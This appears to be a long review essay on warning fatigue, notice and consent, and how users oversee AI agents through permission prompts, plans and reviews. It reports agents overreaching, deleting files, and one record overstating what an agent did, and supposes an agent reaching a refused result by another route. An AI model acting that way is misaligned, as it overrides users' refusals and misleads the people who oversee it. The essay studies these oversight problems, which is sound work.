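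People who look at a warning less may still obey it, and few people see 260 images a day inside a scanner. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 102 students installed apps on their own phones over three weeks. The students used an app store that the researchers had secretly built, which listed the permissions each app requested before it was downloaded. They had been told to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and had passed a quiz on these rules.

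At the start, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%. On average, they had seen fewer than five permission warnings per weekday.

Some of this decline may have happened because students learned that installing a "risky" app did no harm, since the researchers had checked that the apps were safe. But students in both groups could learn this, and the researchers had assigned them to the groups at random. The 21-point gap at the end is therefore good evidence that the unchanging appearance itself contributed to the decline.

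Habituated people can also miss a change in what a message says. Vance and colleagues describe an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others (2013) that showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14% recognised the change immediately. In a study by Sunshine and others (2009), people remembered their responses to earlier warnings and repeated them for new ones, even when the risk was different.

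### When doctors override alerts

Hospitals have years of data on how professionals respond to frequent warnings. Prescribing software alerts a doctor when a drug may conflict with the patient's allergies or other medicines, and the doctor can override the alert. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, reports override rates above 90% for current systems. In one of the studies it covers, doctors at two university hospitals overrode 1,183 of 1,302 drug-allergy alerts. In another, at two large academic medical centres, the rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. The review attributes high override rates to alerts that are not specific enough. It adds that fatigue from one type of alert may make doctors less responsive to other types.

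A doctor who overrides an alert has not necessarily ignored it, though. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined a year of alerts at a Saudi hospital. Doctors overrode 92.2% of the 7,098 alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended. If they did what they said, many of these alerts worked even though the prescription went ahead.

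Many alerts do not need a response. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them, but pharmacists who reviewed overrides thought a recommendation was needed in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of blood thinners triggered about half of the alerts.

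A doctor who overrides almost everything is therefore usually right, which makes the exceptions hard to catch. But doctors accepted 79.2% of the pharmacists' recommendations, so they were willing to reconsider a decision once someone had picked out the cases that mattered.

### Warnings that people heed

People do not ignore all warnings. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt used data from the Firefox and Chrome browsers to see how users responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Some warned of malware (harmful software) or phishing (sites that impersonate others to steal information). Others were SSL warnings, which appear when the browser cannot establish that its connection to a website is secure.

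| Browser and type of warning | Share of warnings that users clicked through |
|---|---|
| Firefox, malware and phishing | About a tenth |
| Chrome, malware and phishing | About a quarter |
| Firefox, SSL | About a third |
| Chrome, SSL | 70.2% |

So users heeded most warnings of three of the four kinds, and Akhawe and Felt concluded that security experts should not give up on communicating with users. WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013) quotes Akhawe and Felt's two possible explanations for the fourth kind, which are that users were ignoring valid warnings or that Chrome was annoying them with invalid ones and perhaps causing fatigue.

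False alarms are probably one reason people stop reading notices. An SSL warning often appears because a harmless site has misconfigured its security settings, while a malware warning usually means that the page is on a list of known threats. How often warnings appear also matters. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, so its users had fewer repeated SSL warnings to dismiss. According to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*, Akhawe and Felt advised designers to limit the number of warnings users see.

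The browsers also differed in design. Firefox users had to get through a second dialog box to go past an SSL warning, while Chrome made it easier to continue. The original comparison cannot isolate the effect of design, because the two browsers also had different users. But Google later tested a new SSL warning within Chrome that used visual cues to steer people towards the safe choice, and adherence rose by nearly 30 percentage points. After the general release, it rose from 37% to 62%.

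Privacy policies lack the advantages of browser warnings. A browser warning blocks the page at the moment of danger, whereas a policy appears at sign-up and any harm may come years later. People can also easily leave a suspicious page and try the next search result, but refusing a privacy policy usually means giving up the service.

### Whether to abandon notices or repair them

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued against mandatory notices in general, across fields such as lending and medicine. For a disclosure law to work, lawmakers must require the right information, organisations must explain it well, and people must read it, understand it and use it to decide better. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that at least one of these steps almost always fails. Shortening a notice to avoid overloading readers means leaving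 out things that matter. Even excellent notices accumulate until nobody has time to read them all. Lawmakers keep requiring them partly because a notice seems cheap and provokes less opposition than direct regulation.

Daniel Solove, also a legal scholar, reached a related conclusion about privacy in 2013. He argues that even a diligent, well-informed person could not manage their privacy through notice and consent, an approach he calls *privacy self-management*. People deal with too many organisations, and much of the harm comes from combining pieces of data that seemed harmless when the person disclosed each one. He compares the task to homework, which can become unmanageable even if each assignment is reasonable. But he does not want to abandon consent, because the law would then make people's choices for them.

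Defenders of notices have proposed several repairs, the most obvious being to make them more prominent. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler found that this had little effect on how many software shoppers read a licence. Those who did read were equally likely to buy whether or not the terms were one-sided. In a 2016 submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, Obar argued that notice and choice are a great start but badly inadequate on their own. He recommended giving people help, on the model of the services that guide millions of Canadians through their taxes.

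Software can also make some of the decisions. With Global Privacy Control, a user sets a preference once and the browser sends it to every website. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit et al., 2026) explains that two earlier schemes of this kind failed because nobody enforced them. California now requires companies to honour the new signal, and from 2027 every browser must include it. The signal reduces the number of notices, but *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz et al., 2026) objects that users must still make an informed decision and cannot vary it by site or type of data. It proposes that randomly selected assemblies hear evidence and decide on everyone's behalf, though this has not yet been put into practice.

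Another defence of notices is that they are useful even when their intended readers ignore them. McDonald and Cranor report that the US Federal Trade Commission did not require companies to post privacy policies but treated breaking a published one as deception, so a policy that no customer had read could still support a case against the company. Journalists and researchers also use policies. Kochar and colleagues, for example, reviewed the privacy policies, help pages and developer documents for 30 products to find out what controls AI companies offer. Because every customer gets the same policy, one outsider who reads it closely can expose a bad practice that affects millions.

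This is the strongest argument for keeping notices, but it supports them as a public record, not as evidence of consent. Treating them as consent can do harm. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies of contracts involving fraud, in which clauses people had not read when they signed still disadvantaged them once they discovered the deception. A household that loses its files and then learns that its agent had announced the loss might similarly blame itself for not reading the message.

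### What carries over to agents

An announcement such as "I am cancelling your cloud-storage plan at 18:00" takes seconds to read and concerns one imminent act. In length and timing it is closer to a browser warning than to a privacy policy, so estimates of reading time for privacy policies do not apply directly. However, Kochar and colleagues argue that notice and choice works even worse with agents, because an agent can pass data to parties the user does not know about. In their example, a user asks an agent to book a trip, and the agent passes the user's name and dates to a travel agent's system, which passes them to a hotel's. An announcement that the trip is booked would be short partly because it left out these transfers.

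A single message may be quick to read, but an agent can send hundreds. Suppose reading one and thinking about it takes 20 seconds, which costs 2.5 cents at McDonald and Cranor's value for time at home. In the cloud-storage example, stopping the cancellation is worth $30 on average, the $50 expected loss minus the $20 saving. Reading every message is then worthwhile if at least one in 1,200 reveals a mistake of that size in time to prevent it. At their value for time at work, each message costs 20 cents to read, and the threshold becomes one in 150. If the agent also announces every file it renames, the proportion could easily fall below that.

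These thresholds assume that the user can stop the action. If an objection stops it only half the time, mistakes have to be twice as common to justify reading the message. If the user can neither stop the action nor prepare for it, reading the message prevents nothing, so it makes sense to ignore the message.

The calculation also depends on the person recognising the important message when they read it. Habituation makes this less likely, especially if the message has the same format as the hundred before it. The students in the app-store experiment became much less careful even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day and knew exactly what to look for. The evidence on drug alerts and browser warnings suggests that an agent should interrupt its user rarely and make important messages look different, but this works only if the agent can tell which messages are important.

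The argument that notices are useful as a public record is weaker for AI agents' announcements. A privacy policy has millions of potential readers, including journalists and regulators, while an announcement in a household's chat has only one or two. If they miss it, nobody else is likely to object before the 18:00 deadline.

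## How users handle agents' permission prompts

An agent that asks for permission can't go ahead just because the user missed a message, but the user can still press "allow" without reading the prompt. Most of the evidence on how often people do this comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on the user's computer and may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

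Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 testers whom the company hired through a research vendor. They coded in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

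The testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times, or in 13.6% of cases. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an *automated reviewer*, a model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. The reviewer blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Some of these figures are calculated by subtraction from Anthropic's report of how often the testers and the reviewer disagreed.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
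|---|---|---|
| **Automated reviewer blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Automated reviewer allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

People rarely caught the dangerous commands that the model reviewer missed. They stopped only 6 of the 116 it allowed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that were hard for the model seem to have been hard for people too. If both had needed to approve each command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the reviewer alone.

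The testers also did worse later in sessions, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with *approval fatigue*, a decline in scrutiny as a person answers more permission prompts, and it resembles the habituation researchers have found with security warnings. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, that would explain some of the difference.

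Fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the failures, because the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Some may have arrived with the habit of approving prompts, and others may not have understood what the command would do. Shorter sessions would not solve either problem.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results while announcing that the automated reviewer would become the default for most individual users, so it had an interest in human review looking weak. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The testers also weren't working on their own projects. Someone paid to finish a task in a test environment may reasonably assume that nothing in it is worth protecting, while a developer with a real database at risk might look harder. But people who know they are being evaluated may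 take more care than usual. These problems make 13.6% a poor estimate for developers in general, but the true figure would have to be several times higher for command-by-command approval to be reliable protection.

A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100% in this comparison, so the rate of wrongly blocked actions also matters. Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees. The reviewer also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had taken more initiative than the user wanted. Anthropic conceded that switching to the reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, though the later experiment suggests that few people are that careful.

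### What approval rates reveal

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from 93% in the earlier account. The rate alone can't show whether users approve prompts without reading them. If an agent asks permission 1,000 times, ten of them for dangerous actions, and the user refuses 30 requests, the approval rate is 97% whether the user refused all ten dangerous actions or none of them. Anthropic notes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Distinguishing careful users from careless ones requires an experiment that plants a known danger.

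Many users take steps to avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system) run without a prompt. Many of these rules were very broad. Some allowed any command, and many more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent almost the same freedom. 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Someone who allows every Python program in order to stop one repetitive prompt also loses the chance to refuse a Python program that deletes their files.

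Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect different users and different work. Still, manual approval let some serious mistakes through in real projects, as it did in tests.

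### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

A user may read a prompt carefully and still approve something harmful, because prompts often show the command without its consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. The reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026 and covered 13 products. They described 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused known harm.

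The user's review was one of the causes in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without individual approval, often by turning on what developers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. Some reports are in both groups.

For example, an agent may ask to run "cargo build", a standard command that assembles a program. If the program relies on a component that an attacker has tampered with, the build can read the user's SSH key, a secret file that gives access to other computers, and change the user's command-line settings, but the prompt shows only the two harmless-looking words. Similarly, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" approves whatever the script contains. Prompts that show longer commands can be just as unhelpful. When a user asked the coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file, the prompt displayed a dense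 script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result.

In another report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". In a shell command, that character normally stands for the user's home directory, so the agent deleted the whole directory. A user could have read the whole request and still thought it was fine.

Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered from the harm these mistakes caused, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss. However, people are more likely to report dramatic losses than minor ones, so neither this percentage nor the count of 31 uninformative prompts shows how common such cases are in everyday use.

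Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive users to approve everything. Accident reports can't prove users' motives, but the conclusion makes sense because reading a prompt takes time and prevents little if it doesn't help the user tell a safe command from a harmful one.

The household's agent could have the same problem. The prompt "Run cancel_subscription for plan 4471?" is accurate, but even an attentive user would probably approve it. "Cancel cloud storage and delete 3,200 files, some with no other copy?" would give the same user a reason to refuse. To write the second prompt, the software must determine what the cancellation does. This is feasible for files on the user's own computer, where the operating system can record every change, but much harder when the effect depends on a storage provider's terms.

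Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle agents' permission prompts. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

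The 47.7% is hard to square with testers missing 86% of dangerous commands. Survey respondents probably described themselves too favorably, and as volunteers, they may care about permissions more than most developers do. People can also read a prompt carefully and still not understand it. One interviewee described approving an action and then seeing the agent do something they hadn't expected.

Practitioners try to save their attention for important requests. Of those surveyed, 76.6% check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible, but it works only if the prompt shows what kind of action the agent will take. "Cargo build" looks neither destructive nor surprising, so someone who follows this approach would give it little scrutiny.

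Showing only commands also makes refusals ambiguous. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while fixing a bug. Codex eventually stopped asking but continued the work, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with the earlier refusals. A user who refuses a command may object to that command or to the result it would produce. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say which they mean. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may have clicked "allow" because they were tired or had a deadline.

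### Plain language and rules written in advance

People can struggle with permission prompts even when they are written in everyday language, so unclear commands are not the whole problem. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such prompts with 113 Americans who did not work in software. The participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Each prompt described the action in plain words, including any amount or recipient.

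Yan compared three arrangements. In the first, participants allowed or denied every action. In the second, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. In the third, participants first wrote four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

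| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

User-written rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

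The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision until the assistant tried to act. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Their assistants attempted 245 acts of overreach. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, "allow" rules let 15 through, and the other 199 produced a prompt. Participants approved 133 of those prompts, so they had personally approved 133 of the 148 acts of overreach that went ahead.

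Choosing "ask" seems cautious, and it was reasonable for people who did not know what would happen that day. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the airport ride the user wanted as well as the lounge pass nobody had requested. But participants also preferred "ask" for private information, where only 10 of 35 chose "never", even though it would have blocked two acts of overreach and nothing useful. Some people also abandoned a limit they had stated minutes earlier, when they were asked before the simulation how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. Participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions that matched their earlier "never" answers.

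Yan's experiment can't show why people with rules approved more of the prompts they saw. They may have assumed that anything reaching them had already passed a check. The strictest participants may also have set "never" and so not seen those prompts, which would leave more permissive people answering them. The second explanation can't account for the weaker protection overall, because the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked.

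Unlike Anthropic's, the automated review in this study could only allow an action or refer it to the user. It referred all seven acts of overreach, and users approved 46.1% of the resulting prompts. Even if such a reviewer detects every questionable action, the protection it provides therefore depends on how well users answer the prompts.

Some of these approvals may have been good decisions. Yan counted calling the airport to confirm a flight as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but nearly everyone approved the call, including all 31 participants who saw the prompt under their own rules. If they understood the request and were happy with it, the call was not unwanted. The blocking rates therefore measure whether users held the agent to its original task, and probably overstate how many unwanted actions got through. Participants also had less reason than usual to refuse, since no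 real money or messages were at stake. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the gap in the original random sample was similar, at 25 points.

Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, over four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands, even though much of the overreach was mild. This could be because Yan's participants saw plain descriptions and only 18 prompts, and had nothing to do but supervise the assistant, while Anthropic's testers saw commands while trying to get other work done. The studies differ in too many ways to show which factor mattered most, but they suggest that people review better when they can understand the request and have nothing else to do. Agent users usually have other things to do, which is why they delegated the task.

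Participants felt equally in control under all three arrangements, so asking users whether they feel in control is a poor way to measure their actual control.

### Reviewing plans and results

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. So users who seem to approve everything do object when they are asked about the work as a whole.

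A plan is easier to judge than individual permission prompts because it describes the work in terms of what the user wants. It is also more worth reading, since one answer covers many later actions, and it arrives before the agent has done anything, when it is still simple to change course. If the household's agent proposes "cancel the music, gym and cloud-storage subscriptions", the user can easily strike out the third. Twenty minutes later, the cloud-storage cancellation would appear as a prompt about plan 4471, among many others.

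Users may reject a plan because they prefer another design or forgot to mention a requirement, which are seldom reasons to reject an individual command. The 39% therefore does not show that people detect danger better in plans than in commands. To compare the two fairly, Anthropic would have to insert a dangerous step into a plan and count how many people object.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how much users delegated and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but once a problematic action was visible, those strategies did not improve users' success in stopping it as much. Whether users intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed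 their judgement.

Plans therefore seem better at preventing trouble than at helping users catch it later. An approved plan also can't cover steps the agent improvises when something fails. Agents don't always follow the plan either, a common complaint in the posts Mittal and colleagues collected. Approving a plan gives the user a veto over later actions only if the software compares those actions with the plan and asks again when they differ.

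Users can also review an agent's finished work, but they miss errors there too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays a record of its steps. In the first study, one participant asked it to put a pizza in an online shopping cart. According to the record, the agent had added three items. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two.

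For the third study, the researchers built a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each one to the relevant step. Participants judged whether the agent's answers to research questions were correct, half with the old display and half with the new one. They took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the old one.

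Participants were barely more accurate with the new display, making 37 correct judgements out of 48 (77%) compared with 35 (73%). The published averages imply that the two extra successes were right answers that people no longer rejected by mistake. Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but they were more confident when they did so with the new one, at 4.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.64. The green ticks may have reassured them, because one appeared beside every requirement the agent judged it had met, even if it was wrong.

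Twelve participants are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and checking an answer differs from stopping an action. But they were familiar with agents, had the record in front of them and spent nearly four minutes on each judgement, while Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt when they approved every action. If the record consists of the agent's own claims, more time and a clearer record would probably help users less than expected.

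Active checking has a similar limitation. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested agents' work and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence needed to expose a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. In the household's case, a user might check that the storage charge is gone from the next bill, which would confirm the cancellation but not show what happened to the files.

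### What experienced users do

People require manual approval less often as they gain experience with agents. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and its other services in a study published in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

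Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users manage by exception, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Other research supports the idea that developers move their oversight to different points in the work. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, monitored it live and reviewed its work afterwards. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 70.1% said they watch more closely when the work is important or risky.

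The less favourable reading is that users have become less attentive. They tire of prompts, turn them off and then notice only the problems that happen to be visible. The falling block rate among Anthropic's testers fits this reading, as does a survey in which a third of practitioners admitted to becoming less careful. In the same survey, 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

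The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it first appears. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but someone who has turned prompts off has to interrupt it. Interruptions would therefore rise somewhat even if experienced users objected no more often than before. Many interruptions have nothing to do with danger. People gave missing technical context or corrections as the reason for 32% of them, and 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others stopped the agent because they already had the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves.

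The rise in automatic approval is also ambiguous. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some new users may have wanted to give it more autonomy from the start but only later found the setting. People who had bad experiences may also have quit before reaching 750 sessions, leaving users who were more trusting or had easier work.

Both readings could be true of the same person, who might watch closely during a database change and ignore the agent while it writes tests. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know which actions users interrupted and when. If users are supervising by exception, they should interrupt mostly during risky actions, before those actions finish. If they have stopped paying attention, they should interrupt mostly after visible failures, such as an error message or an agent that has stopped responding, and let harmful commands run when there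 is no visible problem.

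## Whether the user can refuse

A user may read and understand a permission prompt but still say yes because they would lose too much by saying no. *Take-it-or-leave-it terms* are the extreme case. The organisation explains everything, but the person can refuse only by giving up the whole service. Someone who objects to one clause in an app's terms can't strike it out and keep the app. If they agree, that is poor evidence that they accept the clause, because they may just want the app.

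### Freely given consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, tries to separate the two. When an organisation relies on consent to process personal data, the person must have given it freely. Article 7(4) requires anyone judging this to take "utmost account" of whether the provider made its service conditional on consent to processing that the service doesn't need. For example, a map app can reasonably stop working without the user's location, which it needs to give directions, but it doesn't need the user's contact list.

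The GDPR's recitals, which explain how to interpret its articles, go further. Under recital 42, consent isn't free if the person has no genuine choice or can't refuse or withdraw "without detriment". Under recital 43, consent is doubtful where one side has much more power, such as a public authority dealing with a citizen. Consent is also presumed not to be free if the provider asks for it once to cover several kinds of processing that it could reasonably have separated, or makes the service depend on consent it doesn't need.

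None of this settles how much detriment is too much. Companies and regulators have argued for years about whether a provider may charge people who refuse.

### Meta's consent-or-pay model

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, turned to consent as the legal basis for its personalised advertising in Europe after its earlier legal grounds failed. From November 2023, European users could either let Meta use their data for personalised ads or pay a monthly subscription for a version without ads. Agreeing took one click, while a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB put the price of withdrawing consent at €251.88 a year.

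In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued a non-binding opinion on the model. The Board concluded that in most cases large platforms can't obtain valid consent if they offer only these two choices, and urged them to consider a free version with less intrusive advertising.

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms, is stricter. As BEUC's *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026) explains, Meta must offer a less personalised but equivalent service to people who refuse consent, and can't make the service conditional on consent. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for the choice it had offered until November 2024, between consenting and paying a fee. Verdict reports that the Commission objected to the lack of an equivalent service that used less data. The International Center for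 Law & Economics' *A First Take on the European Commission's DMA Decision Against Meta*, written before the full decision was public, infers that the Commission also found the combination of a two-way choice and a fee coercive.

Meta is contesting the fine in court. It argues that the Commission wrongly assessed the version without ads, misinterpreted an earlier EU judgment and ignored the views of data protection authorities, according to MLex's *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court* (2025). Since 2023 Meta has defended the subscription by citing a ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice said that people who refuse must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

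Paying is arguably a real alternative. Facebook costs money to run, subscribers get the whole service, and few people would say a newspaper coerces its readers by charging them. Someone who refuses both to pay and to see personalised ads is asking others to cover the cost. *How will the EU DMA "pay or consent" decision impact Meta's business?* adds that the Commission ignored the small European businesses that use these ads to find customers.

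The argument about small businesses is relevant to whether the rule is good policy, but it doesn't make a user's consent any freer. The argument about paying is stronger, though how strong depends on the price. Suppose someone would pay at most €60 a year to avoid being tracked. If the price is €251.88, they will agree to tracking even though they object to it. Their agreement shows only that they would rather accept tracking than pay that much. They also can't replace Facebook as easily as they could replace a newspaper, because their friends are on it.

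Meta added a free version with less personalised ads in November 2024, but users reached it only after first choosing ads over a subscription. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups that has coordinated complaints against Meta, thinks most users never reached it, because a screen after the first choice told them they were "all set". RTÉ reports that the European Commission warned Meta in June 2025 of possible daily fines. The Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) announced that Meta would offer a new choice from January 2026, and that the Commission would then seek evidence on its impact and uptake.

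BEUC acknowledges some improvements in the January version, including the removal of the "all set" screen. It objects that the less personalised option still comes later in the process, that Meta describes it unfavourably, and that the personalised option is probably preselected. People who choose less personalised ads also get breaks that interrupt their browsing. BEUC argues that having less data doesn't force Meta to add these breaks. Meta could reply that the breaks make up for the lower revenue from less personalised ads, but in that case the users who choose those ads are making up the difference with their time.

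In its March 2026 compliance summary, Meta (2026) called the changes "mandated" and defended personalised ads as a huge benefit to users and advertisers. The European Commission's *Commission publishes 2025 report on the Digital Markets Act implementation* (2026) lists the 2025 decision among the Commission's closed proceedings. In late 2026, it still appeared unsettled whether the January version complies with the law and whether the court will uphold the fine.

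### What it costs to refuse an agent

Users don't usually pay a fee to refuse an agent's action, but refusing can burden them in other ways. In the cloud-storage example, stopping the cancellation is worth $30 on average. If refusing is more trouble than $30 is worth to the household, it makes sense for the household to approve a cancellation it doesn't want.

A user can lack a real veto when a refusal ends the task. Suppose the agent is working through a list of subscriptions and stops altogether if the user rejects one cancellation. If keeping that subscription is worth $30 to the user and the remaining cancellations would save $45, the user loses more by refusing than by approving. The user will approve, and the approval will look the same in the log as genuine agreement.

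A refusal can also destroy finished work. The agent may have spent an hour comparing plans, filling in forms and drafting messages to providers. If the software discards all of this when the user rejects a step, the household loses time or pays usage charges to have it redone. The later the user refuses, the more work is lost. The danger may also first become visible near the end, for example on a final page where the provider discloses that it will delete the files.

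Other refusals are easy but achieve little. If the agent asks again every month, the household has to refuse every time to keep the files. Suppose the user correctly refuses nine times out of ten. Over five requests, the chance of refusing every time is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the cancellation has a 41% chance of going ahead. This assumes that the user stays equally careful, which is doubtful given the research on repeated warnings.

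The agent may reach the same result by another route. After the user rejects the "cancel subscription" call, the agent could email the provider's support desk, remove the payment card so that the plan lapses, or switch to a free plan too small for the files. A refusal that covers only one tool call stops none of these. The agent may have taken the refusal as an objection to the method, so it isn't necessarily defying the user.

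### The answers that products accept

What a user loses by refusing depends partly on which answers the software accepts. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined the public documentation of 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen ask for approval during the work, and they accept several kinds of answer.

| Answers the user can give | Examples | What the user could do about the cloud-storage plan |
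|---|---|---|
| Allow or deny this action | ChatGPT Actions, Manus | Deny the cancellation this time |
| Allow always | Claude Code, Copilot CLI | Approve this and later cancellations together |
| Approve, edit or reject | LangChain | Change the request so that it cancels the gym instead |
| Approve with feedback | Devin, Microsoft Agent Framework | Write "keep the storage, cancel the rest" on the plan |
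| Allow, warn, require an extra check or deny | Cursor's administrator settings | Require an extra check before any cancellation |

The survey has no separate category for rejecting with instructions, such as "no, look for a cheaper storage plan". The closest is approval with feedback. Editing and instructions both make refusing easier, because the agent gets an alternative and can carry on. Editing is more reliable because it changes the request that the software will run, while an instruction is usually more text for the model, which may follow it imperfectly. Wang and colleagues see the same weakness in rules that users write in plain language, because the product relies on the model to follow them.

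The most common design among the 15 products lets the user allow or deny an action once, with an option to remember the choice. The remembered choice is usually a yes, and each remembered yes expands what the agent may do. Some products also let users prohibit actions permanently, but only through settings or command options, not from the prompt.

Wang and colleagues name only two products that support narrowing an agent's permissions later, OpenClaw and Cursor (through its administrator settings), though they mention elsewhere that Claude Code users can do so by editing its settings. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) report more positive results. Most of the five commercial agents they tested, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, let users change permissions over time, whereas only 6 of 21 systems proposed by researchers and developers clearly did. One exception among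 the commercial agents was Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer. Once a session had permission to delete files in a folder, they found no way to withdraw that permission within the app.

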